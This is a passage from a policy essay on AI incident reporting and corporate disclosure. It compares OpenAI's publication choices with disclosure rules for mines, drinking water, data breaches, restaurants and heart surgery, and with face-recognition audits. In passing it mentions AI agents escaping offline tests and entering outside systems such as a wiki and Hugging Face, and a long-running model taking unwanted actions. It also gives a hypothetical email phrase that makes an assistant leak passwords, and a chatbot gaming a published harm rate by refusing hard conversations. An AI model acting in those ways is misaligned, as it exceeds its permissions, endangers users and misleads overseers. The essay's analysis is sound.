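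Vague definitions also help companies that would rather not report. Wei and Heim describe how US carmakers, when a regulator's rules on safety defects were unclear, denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. One later recalled cars for the problem it had disputed. Precise definitions can have gaps too. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, companies failed to report thefts in which the intruder had also taken the encryption key.

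It would make sense to require near-miss reports for a short list of recognisable events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test meant to be offline, and to leave other reports voluntary. Developers could group similar events into one report. Under this requirement, OpenAI would have reported what its staff saw in late May, provided that they recognised it and told whoever files the reports.

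### The people who never hear

Confidential reports help affected people only if someone passes the information on. A report to Brussels would not have told the wiki's moderators whose agents were filling their site. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a little harsh, since the guidance's ten practices include coordinating with affected parties and sharing information publicly. But the practices are voluntary, and the guidance is written mainly for organisations that train and test agents, not for the people whose systems those agents enter.

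If an agency receives a warning and does nothing, and the problem gets worse, both the agency and the company have a reason to keep the warning secret. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports at all if they expect the contents to make them look bad. Wei and Heim therefore see some advantage in sending voluntary reports to an agency that does not regulate the industry, as happens in aviation.

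Governments may have other reasons to keep quiet. The White House statement that demanded incident reports also promised that America would lead the world in AI. Kolt and colleagues say any government body receiving these reports should be independent enough to act impartially. But *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026) reported in November that staff at the federal AI centre, which helped write the October guidance, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone suppressed an incident report, but the public would have trouble finding out if someone did.

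Supporters can reply that confidentiality need not be permanent or complete. NASA publishes anonymised reports, and California's emergency office must publish yearly summaries. GovAI wants regulators to make sure lessons reach the whole industry. Outsiders could then check whether the same failures kept happening and ask what the government had done about them.

However, anonymity is much harder to preserve in AI than in aviation. There are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading developers, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to guess which company a report describes. Anyone in the industry would have recognized both companies in a summary of the Hugging Face breach that named neither. To hide the developer's identity, the government would often have to remove the details that made the report useful.

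Delaying publication is more practical. A regulator could publish each report once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period if it hasn't, leaving out any prompt or method that would still help an attacker. But the regulator would have to make sure the developer told affected people straight away, because a report published next year would be little help to someone relying on a chatbot's medical advice this week.

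## The case for letting the company decide what to publish

The remaining option is to require no reporting, even in confidence, and let the company decide what to publish, when, and for whom. Most disclosure by AI developers already works this way. The closest thing to a public defence comes from Chris Lehane, a veteran lobbyist who joined OpenAI in April 2024 and leads its policy work. He was interviewed for *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), an essay that first ran in the New York Times. "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics," he said. Lehane wanted the economists on his team to "inform smart public-policy making" and not to do "niche" academic research.

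There are reasonable grounds for letting a company decide what to publish. It has a limited number of researchers, and nobody expects it to run every study that an academic might find interesting. It may also know better than outsiders which of its numbers are reliable. The case also rests on four other arguments, about alarm, privacy, standards and hype.

### Alarm, privacy and the missing standard

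An early figure can mislead people if it comes without context. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against "overstating immediate disruption and understating long-run impact", and a forecast of job losses could easily overstate the immediate disruption. It could even help cause those losses. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same, so the cuts may come sooner than efficiency would justify. Hitzig was describing executives' announcements, but a forecast from OpenAI might well have a similar effect.

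However, people will hear forecasts whether or not OpenAI publishes its research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent much of the year before Sun's essay predicting that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear by 2030. If companies don't publish their data, the public has less evidence for judging such predictions. A company worried about misinterpretation can publish its assumptions and a range of outcomes along with its forecast.

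Lehane has also said that alarming talk can be dangerous. Saunders recounts that after someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026, Lehane told the SF Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". He was criticizing how other people talk about AI. It doesn't follow that a company should hold back its own measurements, and data such as a table showing who uses ChatGPT is unlikely to inspire an attack.

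Privacy is a better argument, but a limited one. To learn how ChatGPT affects people's choice of career, a person or program has to read conversations in which users discuss their grades, their debts and perhaps their health. A company should not publish those conversations. It should also be careful with small groups, since a figure for the women over 60 in one rural county who use ChatGPT to look for work might describe two or three identifiable people. But it can leave out the small groups and publish national percentages. OpenAI's estimates of distress and Anthropic's rates of disempowerment both came from private conversations, and neither identifies anyone.

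OpenAI argued that there was no agreed standard for which odd behaviour to report after Reuters exposed its agents' posts on the German wiki. Without a standard, a company that reports all odd behaviour may bury the important cases, and one that reports only some will face accusations of hiding the rest. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category cleanly.

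But a company can write its own standard. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define one, and it published its reporting framework 12 days after the Reuters story. It could presumably have done so earlier in the summer, when some of its staff already knew about the wiki.

### Candour that reads as hype

AI companies face an unusual problem when they disclose bad news. A report that a model is dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, so people can dismiss the report as hype. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi described how outsiders hear AI leaders talk about doom and conclude that "it's just hype". Investors can be just as dismissive of warnings about job losses. David George, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of an AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy" and "unhelpful marketing" in an essay that Fortune (2026)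 covered.

This suspicion seems to have affected how OpenAI publicised at least one safety report, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The report appeared on 20 July, the day before the company announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. It describes a model trained to work on long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not caught. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI did not share the report on its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotion. OpenAI has not published that reasoning itself. Dean Ball, who works there, did post about the report, writing that the solution was "neither alarmism nor complacency".

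The newsletter described the worry as plausible and the decision as a good one. It praised OpenAI for publishing "one hell of a candid report", but strongly criticised the decision to put the model back into use. So at least one demanding reader could distinguish candour from marketing.

Fear of looking boastful is a reason to publish quietly and in a dry tone, but a poor reason to publish nothing. It may even be a reason to publish more, because a vague statement that a model has become frighteningly capable is hard to distinguish from an advertisement. Readers can do more with a report that covers what the model did, how often, what the company had failed to test for, and what went wrong after the repair. It also helps to publish failures that make the product look bad without making it look powerful, such as wrong answers about tax.

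The argument about hype also hardly applies to most of the research that OpenAI has reportedly neglected. For example, a study finding that fewer women than men use ChatGPT wouldn't lead people to buy subscriptions.

### The dispute over OpenAI's research

In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish economic research with negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace (summarised in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). The issue had reportedly led at least two people to quit. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who had co-written research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. Around the time he left, he reportedly wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less functioning as the company's advocacy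 arm.

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reportedly ran the team and answered to Lehane, whose job is to defend the company's interests in public debate. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but readers would trust it more if they were confident the team would also have published a disappointing number.

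Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for artificial general intelligence, had complained about limits on publishing before Lehane's role drew attention. When he left in October 2024, he listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every important topic. His complaint is milder than Cunningham's. Heavy review can slow all research, whether or not it reflects well on the company, and Brundage still called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

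Sun's essay of 30 April 2026 went further, citing "multiple sources" to report that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" projects that could produce unflattering results. It listed five subjects. Lehane concentrated instead on the benefits of AI, such as the jobs and growth that OpenAI's data centres would create. Saunders, who writes about the politics of AI, connects each of the five subjects to a current public debate. The table also includes a judgement on whether OpenAI could have solved the underlying problem alone.

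| Subject of the research | What people could have used it for | Could OpenAI have solved the problem alone? |
|---|---|---|
| AI's environmental impact | Deciding where to allow data centres and who pays for their power | No, though it could reduce its own footprint |
| The gender gap in ChatGPT use | Estimating whose jobs are most at risk | No |
| The urban–rural divide in ChatGPT use | Seeing which places are adopting AI and which are not | No |
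| How ChatGPT guides users' career decisions | Choosing a degree or a first job | Partly, by changing how ChatGPT answers |
| Long-run economic forecasts | Planning taxes, benefits and retraining | No |

Saunders says Lehane "killed or sidelined" this research, which is stronger than Sun's wording. A company can deprioritise a study by never starting it, stopping it halfway or not publishing the finished results, and Sun's essay doesn't establish which happened in each case. This matters because a duty to publish known harms would apply only to results that exist. Saunders thinks OpenAI produced long-run forecasts and chose not to publish them, but Sun doesn't report that.

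The sourcing is respectable but limited. Sun interviewed more than 50 people for the essay over two and a half months, according to jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*. But the essay covers the whole industry, and Sun does not say in it how many of the interviewees described the five projects. WIRED's sources and Sun's may also overlap. Still, Cunningham's message and the accounts in both articles describe the same pressure, and Lehane did not deny to Sun that the company had passed over some kinds of research.

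Lehane answered that he preferred practical work, but by that standard some of the choices look odd. State legislators have been writing laws on who should pay for the electricity that data centres use, and according to Saunders they had to rely on utility filings and the industry's claims. A study of OpenAI's own energy and water use would have informed public policy about as directly as research can. Lehane has strong views on the subject, too. *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a memo in which he compared support for a moratorium on data centres to the 2002 vote for war in Iraq. His preference for practical work is easier to defend in the case of long-run forecasting, which even Saunders considers premature for such a young technology.

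OpenAI can also point to its own publications. In a workforce blueprint, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it aimed "to be first to truth about AI's impacts" and that some jobs would disappear. In its report on the jobs transition, it promised to share data widely with workers, firms and policymakers. In June 2026, after Sun's essay, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, through which selected outside researchers study AI's economic effects. This could be a good answer to the complaint, since outsiders have less reason to protect the company. But OpenAI selects the researchers, so the strength of this answer depends largely on whether it picks sceptics and whether they can publish unwelcome results without its approval.

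None of this settles the dispute, since a company can publish a great deal about jobs and still avoid the questions it expects to be embarrassing. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has done this, because only people inside the company know which studies its researchers proposed.

### Publishing a problem only with its solution

One of Sun's sources, an employee who had worked with Lehane, said he would refuse to publish any paper about a problem with AI "until we have a solution for it". This is one unnamed person's account, and Lehane described his approach differently.

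Still, several of OpenAI's best-known disclosures fit the rule. OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy after it had begun restoring the old version. It published its estimates of users in distress along with an update that handled such conversations better, and it described the long-running model after pausing it, adding safeguards and restoring limited access. These cases don't prove that the rule exists, because any company would rather announce a problem it has dealt with. There are also exceptions, such as the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI disclosed its part before it had finished investigating, though Hugging Face had already gone public.

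Letting the company decide what to publish makes good sense for an unrepaired security flaw. Suppose a developer finds that a certain phrase in an email makes its assistant forward the user's passwords. If the developer publishes the phrase on Monday and repairs the assistant on Friday, attackers have four days to use it, and most users would never see the warning. It is better to repair the assistant before publishing. Even then, the developer could tell its users on Monday to disconnect the assistant from their email, without explaining why in detail.

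The reported rule makes much less sense when users can protect themselves. Anthropic had no solution to announce when it published its experiment on engineers who learn less with AI, but engineers who read the result can use the assistant differently. Anthropic's study of disempowerment also came without a fix. Sun quotes a user from that study who told Claude, "You made me do stupid things." People about to send a message Claude wrote for them may want to know that others have regretted doing so. Under the rule, Anthropic would not have published either study in January 2026, and might never have published them.

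Anthropic chose to publish them, so companies left to decide for themselves do sometimes disclose. But Anthropic is selective as well. Saunders notes that the results of one of its internal employee surveys became public through a leak.

The rule fails most clearly when someone else has to fix the problem. OpenAI cannot rewrite a state's electricity tariffs, retrain accountants or bring broadband to a rural county. If it waits to publish until it has a solution to problems like these, it will wait indefinitely, and the people who could work on them won't have the data. The hardest problems would then stay secret the longest. Researchers would also learn not to study problems they didn't expect the company to be able to fix.

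A company could more sensibly ask whether anyone outside could do something useful with the information now, and whether publishing it would help someone cause harm. The password flaw fails the second test until the repair is ready. All five subjects in Sun's essay pass both tests, although a long-run forecast would need plenty of caveats.

OpenAI's own proposals show the difficulty of offering solutions first. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper it published in April 2026, suggested a 32-hour working week, a public wealth fund and extra help for workers that would start automatically once measures of job displacement passed a set level. To choose those measures and that level well, a government would need research on who uses AI, where they live and what happens to their work.

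## Does disclosure reduce harm? Evidence from other industries

Whether it matters that a company withholds unflattering findings depends partly on what publishing them would do. For decades, governments have required other industries to publish their failures, and economists have measured some of the results. Harm fell in some industries and seems to have changed little in others. Heart surgery patients in two US states probably ended up worse off.

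A disclosure rule can increase the number of reported failures, as the US order to report car crashes did, so comparing figures from before and after the rule is not enough to show whether it reduced harm. Better studies compare changes over the same period in a group the rule covers and a group it doesn't. If injuries fall by 20% in the first group and 8% in the second, researchers attribute the difference to the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

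### Mines and drinking water

In April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about the financial industry. The section required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include in their financial reports the serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths at their mines. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner usually had to announce it within four business days. There was no materiality test, so owners had to report even citations that no investor would care about.

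The federal mine safety regulator had already been posting its inspection results online since 2000, typically within 24 hours. But its website listed mines one at a time, often under the name of a subsidiary, and few people visited the site.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC. The citation analysis covered 2,726 mines under the rule and 23,533 others. At the mines under the rule, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries fell by 13% relative to the other mines. The study counted only injuries that killed a miner, caused a permanent disability or kept someone off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide. The drop in injuries equals roughly one fewer a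 year for every 500 full-time workers.

Minor citations, which companies did not have to publish, fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors were not recording serious violations as minor ones to go easier on companies that now had more to lose, because minor citations should then have risen. Christensen and colleagues also found no sign that registered companies had started selling more of their most dangerous mines to unregistered owners. Coal mines under the rule did produce about 7% less coal per hour worked, a loss the study values at 0.9% of revenue.

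Investors' reactions may explain part of the fall in injuries. Before the rule, share prices did not noticeably change when the regulator posted an imminent danger order on its website. Once companies had to announce these orders themselves, their shares fell by an average of 0.7% over the five trading days after an order. After a company's first announcement, its shares fell by an average of 2% in two days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promise socially responsible investment. But the role of investors is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the study covered only 206 of these announcements and three-quarters of the companies made none.

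The study's main weakness is that the rule followed a disaster, and public anger may have put more pressure on large listed companies than on private ones. To check this, Christensen and colleagues looked at a 2006 mine safety law that followed an earlier disaster and applied to every mine. Listed and private companies responded in much the same way, which makes it less likely that public anger explains the study's results.

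Rules on drinking water had a similar result. A 1996 law required every community water system in the United States to produce an annual report for its customers on any violations of federal standards, starting in 1998. Systems with up to 500 customers only had to provide the report on request, and those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Larger systems had to mail it to customers, and those serving at least 100,000 people also had to put it online.

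In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that requiring larger utilities to mail water quality reports to customers cut their total violations by 30% to 44%. In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) used national data on more than 46,000 systems. They found that having to disclose cut violations of health standards by about 33%, and that the reduction lasted for at least the four years they could observe. This effect came from the disclosure requirement itself, and mailing the reports did not reliably add to it.

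Baker and colleagues think it most likely that suppliers learned about their own systems by measuring and reporting violations, and then improved their procedures. This is an informed guess, because they had no data on those procedures. Pressure from customers probably doesn't explain the fall in violations. Nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies, and Baker and colleagues calculate that even a household that switched entirely to bottled water for drinking would cut its use of tap water by only about 3%. Pressure from voters is also an unlikely explanation, because violations fell by similar amounts whatever the income or politics of the area.

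Baker and colleagues' estimate for drinking water is less secure than the one for mines. Every community water system had to report in some form, so there was no fully exempt group for comparison, and the result depends more on timing. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Suppliers also take their own samples, and earlier research by Bennear and others found that some timed or chose them to avoid recording a violation. Part of the recorded improvement may therefore not reflect safer water. Baker and colleagues did rule out one form of gaming, in which suppliers kill more bacteria by adding more disinfectant. Disinfectant creates by-products that may cause cancer, but violations for those by-products did not rise.

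Regulators already had records of violations in both industries before the disclosure rules began. Mine owners and water suppliers seem to have improved when they also had to tell other people about them. This is some evidence that informing a government in confidence is not enough. But both industries also had legal limits, and regulators who could punish companies for exceeding them. AI developers face far fewer such rules, so publication might achieve less.

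### Notices of stolen data

Data breach laws require companies to tell people when their personal information is lost or stolen. California's law was one of the first, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Supporters expected the laws to reduce identity theft because people who received a notice could close accounts or freeze their credit reports, and companies would spend more on security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

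US states adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison for 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

This estimate changed a good deal as the work progressed. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes an early version that found no statistically significant effect. *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a version with data up to 2007 that put the reduction at 2%. A later draft, with data up to 2009, put it at 5.7%. More years of data should make an estimate more reliable, but one that has changed this much needs support from other studies.

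The underlying data are also weak. Romanosky and colleagues used complaints that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission. If notices prompt some people to discover a theft and complain, the study understates the benefit of disclosure. Victims also often don't know how the thief got their details, including 56% of those in one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite.

The small effect isn't surprising. iTnews puts the chance of identity theft after a breach at around 2%, so most people who receive a notice have no theft to prevent. People who receive many notices may also start to ignore them. Breaches do not seem to hurt companies much. Romanosky and colleagues mention one study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day of the announcement and soon recovered, and another in which sales at breached companies grew faster than at similar companies over the following year.

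*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled". Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, argues that researchers have wrongly treated these laws as if they all did the same thing. Some require companies to notify regulators or credit agencies as well as consumers. The laws also differ in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a company has to send a notice. Some laws could therefore work well and others do nothing, even if the average effect is small.

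### Restaurant grades

For years the best-known success of disclosure policy was restaurant grading in Los Angeles County. In January 1998 the county began issuing hygiene grades that restaurants could display, and most of its large cities soon made display compulsory. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, that customers paid attention to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

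Ho and colleagues collected more data and found a different explanation for the fall. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state in the years before grading began, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, when the outbreak was already fading. Egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and other precautions, and cases fell throughout the region. In 1998, the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

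Ho and colleagues then reran the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, and found an equally large "effect" there. The original model had assumed that admissions for food-borne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this flaw and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group for Los Angeles, the benefit of grading disappeared.

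Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply in the same journal. They stood by their finding that foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California as a whole, but found no significant difference between Los Angeles and its southern neighbours. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have reduced illness across Southern California. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt this. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, so most of its residents do not regularly eat in Los Angeles. Inspectors also visited each of the county's more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, yet the supposed benefit appeared in full across the whole region within the first three months of grading.

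A randomised trial in King County, which includes Seattle, has since tested restaurant grading directly (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020, *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*). The county introduced a new rating system in stages, in a random order, so that areas still waiting for ratings could serve as the comparison group. The ratings had no appreciable effect on food-borne illness.

This doesn't prove that grades are useless. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, so a single outbreak could change the total a lot. Ho and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their re-analysis that sound methods may miss even a substantial benefit in these data. They also did not re-examine Jin and Leslie's other findings, on inspection scores and customers. Restaurants may well have become cleaner without any measurable fall in illness.

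The grades can be unreliable too. Elias and Ho describe an experiment in which pairs of health inspectors visited the same restaurants and scored them independently. They disagreed about major violations in 60% of inspections, even though they saw identical conditions and agreed on the risks. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, Ho also found that grades in San Diego had become inflated. Inflated grades are of little use to customers because nearly every restaurant gets the same one.

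Customers use hygiene information if they see it while choosing a restaurant. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An explicit warning on the pages of the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning also became less likely to get a second one.

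### Surgeons and the sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery, which showed how many patients died under particular surgeons or at particular hospitals. Patients could use the report cards to look for a good surgeon, and surgeons had a reason to improve. However, a surgeon could improve the published figure by turning away patients who were likely to die.

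Suppose a surgeon operates on 160 fairly healthy patients, of whom two die, and 40 very sick ones, of whom four die. The death rate is six in 200, or 3%. If the surgeon turns away half of the very sick patients, four of the remaining 180 die, and the rate falls to 2.2%. But if four of the 20 patients turned away die without surgery, when only two would have died with it, total deaths rise from six to eight even though the surgeon's record looks better. Officials adjusted the real figures for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that aren't in the official records.

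In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania, which had report cards, with the rest of the country, using national data on heart patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They found that hospitals in the two states began offering fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that did not count towards the report cards. Patients also ended up at hospitals better suited to them, but on balance spending rose and health got worse, particularly among the sicker patients. They conclude that the report cards reduced patients' welfare, "at least in the short run".

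That qualification matters because surgeons and hospitals may take years to improve, and they would gain less from avoiding sick patients if risk adjustment were better. The study also covers only two early programmes. Still, it shows that publishing accurate figures can harm the people they were meant to protect.

Other report cards have had weaker effects. Ho and colleagues mention research in which nursing home ratings made patients only minimally more likely to choose better homes, and another study in which grades given to schools affected house prices at first, but less over time.

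### When publication works, and whether AI harms qualify

Five industries are too few to establish a general rule, but in these five, disclosure seems to work best when companies have to publish a simple measure that is hard to game, when somebody can act on it, and when the company can fix the problem.

The figures for mines were hard to manipulate because government inspectors issued the citations, and a company that misreported an injury risked severe penalties, including prison. Surgeons could change their figures by choosing their patients. Water suppliers' figures were harder to manipulate than surgeons' but easier than mines', since suppliers collected their own samples but had to test them against fixed limits.

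Few measures of AI harm meet this standard. Developers usually define the harm, build the classifier that detects it and decide which conversations to examine. Like the surgeons, they could also improve their published figures by avoiding difficult cases. Suppose a company has to publish the share of its chatbot's conversations about suicide that go badly. It could train the chatbot to answer every message about suicide with only a hotline number. The published rate would fall, but people who might have benefited from a longer conversation would not get one.

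Simple additions to disclosure rules would make it easier to spot when hospitals or companies avoid difficult cases to improve their reported results. New York could have published outcomes for everyone who arrived at a hospital with serious heart disease, whether or not they had surgery. An AI developer could report how often its chatbot refuses to discuss a subject. Outside auditors could choose the sample of conversations, so the company could not pick a quiet week or an easy group of users.

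Disclosure is more likely to help if somebody can act on it, but that need not be the customer. Investors may have put pressure on mine owners, while water suppliers may have acted on their own reports. An AI developer's managers could also act on their own disclosures. Investors may put less pressure on AI developers than on mine owners, because share prices in the mine study generally reacted more strongly when the owner's main business was mining. A report of harm from one chatbot might not matter much to shareholders in a company as varied as Alphabet.

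Users of AI have more choice than customers of a water company, because they can switch chatbots or ask a doctor to check an answer. But they need to know whether a warning applies to them. People who receive a breach notice learn that a company has lost their data, whereas users can't learn from OpenAI's estimates of distress whether they are affected themselves. The estimates are more useful to regulators, researchers and OpenAI's own staff. When an AI agent enters someone's computer system, the developer can often notify the owner directly, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face.

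For disclosure to reduce harm, companies also have to be able to fix the problems they disclose. A mine owner can make a shaft safer and a water supplier can change how it treats the water, though either may have to pay for it. A restaurant in Los Angeles could cook its eggs properly, but it couldn't clean up the ranch that supplied them. AI developers can usually retrain a model, add safeguards or restrict what an agent may do. A hospital that buys a faulty transcription tool has fewer options, so publishing the hospital's error rate would help most if it also put pressure on the tool's maker.

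The table applies these conditions to several AI harms. The judgements are rough.

| Harm | Is there a simple measure that is hard to game? | Can anyone act on it? | Can the developer fix the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents entering outside computer systems | Partly: break-ins are countable, but the developer has to look for them | Yes, the systems' owners and other developers | Mostly, by isolating tests and monitoring agents |
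| Wrong medical advice | Only if experts check a random sample | Yes, patients, doctors and regulators | Partly |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | No, the result depends heavily on the definition and the classifier | Partly, though the most dependent users may find it hardest | Partly |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | Mostly for a whole company, but not for a single model | Yes, investors, customers and local governments | Partly, by using less energy or cleaner energy |
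| Loss of entry-level jobs | No, AI is one cause among many | Yes, governments, schools and workers | Mostly not |

The kind of disclosure rule that worked in mining looks best suited to break-ins by agents. It is poorly suited to job losses, because a developer could do little to improve a bad figure. Governments could still use the figure, but the studies of mines and water measured whether companies reduced the problems they disclosed, not whether disclosure helped anyone else cope with them.

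### Warnings too general to use

Financial reports seem to have reduced injuries in mines, but so far they have been a poor source of information about AI harms. The difference is mostly in what companies must report. Mine owners must list specific citations and deaths, while companies reporting on AI describe the risks that might matter to investors and can do so in very general terms.

The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, and found that in half of the cases the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next report. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms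 to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

Even filings that covered the risk often gave little detail. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Only 1% of incidents led the company to revise its warning to refer to what had happened. Readers could learn from these filings that AI sometimes makes mistakes, but not which product made them, how often, or whether the company had done anything about them.

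Risk disclosures can become less informative when every company makes them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies that described cybersecurity risks in their filings used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their actual exposure, and the link with later breaches weakened. A duty to "disclose AI risks" could easily have the same result. A duty to report the number of serious incidents, with dates and causes, would be harder to satisfy with a standard paragraph.

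### Rules and voluntary posts

These studies provide little evidence about what AI developers achieve by publishing reports voluntarily, because mine owners and water suppliers could not choose a flattering measure, leave out a bad year or stop reporting when the figures got worse. Outsiders could also compare companies, and researchers could compare those under the rule with those outside it.

A voluntary post lacks most of these features. OpenAI was free to leave out the starting rate when it reported fewer undesirable answers about suicide, and it doesn't have to publish the same measure next year. A mine owner with the same freedom could report only on the mines that had become safer.

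Even a standard format doesn't help much if companies can decline to use it. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced restaurant grades from A to D but let each restaurant decide whether to take part. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade, so customers often had to guess what a missing grade meant.

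## Does disclosure reduce harm? Evidence from AI systems

Very few studies have measured whether a harm from an AI system becomes less common after someone discloses it. Most of the direct evidence comes from audits in which outsiders tested a company's product and published what they found. Because the outsiders chose what to measure and when, these audits show how companies respond to exposure but provide only indirect evidence of what companies' own reports achieve.

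### Face recognition after Gender Shades

Gender Shades, an audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three commercial services in May 2017 that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The photographs showed similar numbers of men and women, and of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. All three services made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The published study named the companies as Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, which makes Face++. The New York Times covered the study in February 2018.

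In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that Gender Shades had not named. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between each service's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Service | Named in the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
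|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months, and error rates fell most for darker-skinned women. The two companies that had not been named, Amazon and Kairos, had higher overall error rates than any of the named ones. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being named from progress across the industry. Amazon's error rate could have fallen from 17% to 8.7% over the same period, as large a drop as Face++'s, or it could have stayed the same.

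The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably influenced at least the timing. Kairos's chief executive also responded publicly to the study, but the company's service still misclassified 22.5% of darker-skinned women. Knowing about the problem was evidently not enough, although Kairos was much smaller than Microsoft or IBM and may have had less money to spend on a fix.

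The auditors had also privately sent each company a version of the paper on 19 December 2017, with company names removed, and told them when the public version would appear. IBM had updated results ready for the public release, so it must have begun work before the bad press arrived. A confidential warning with a publication date may have much of the same effect as publication, though that effect could depend on the date.

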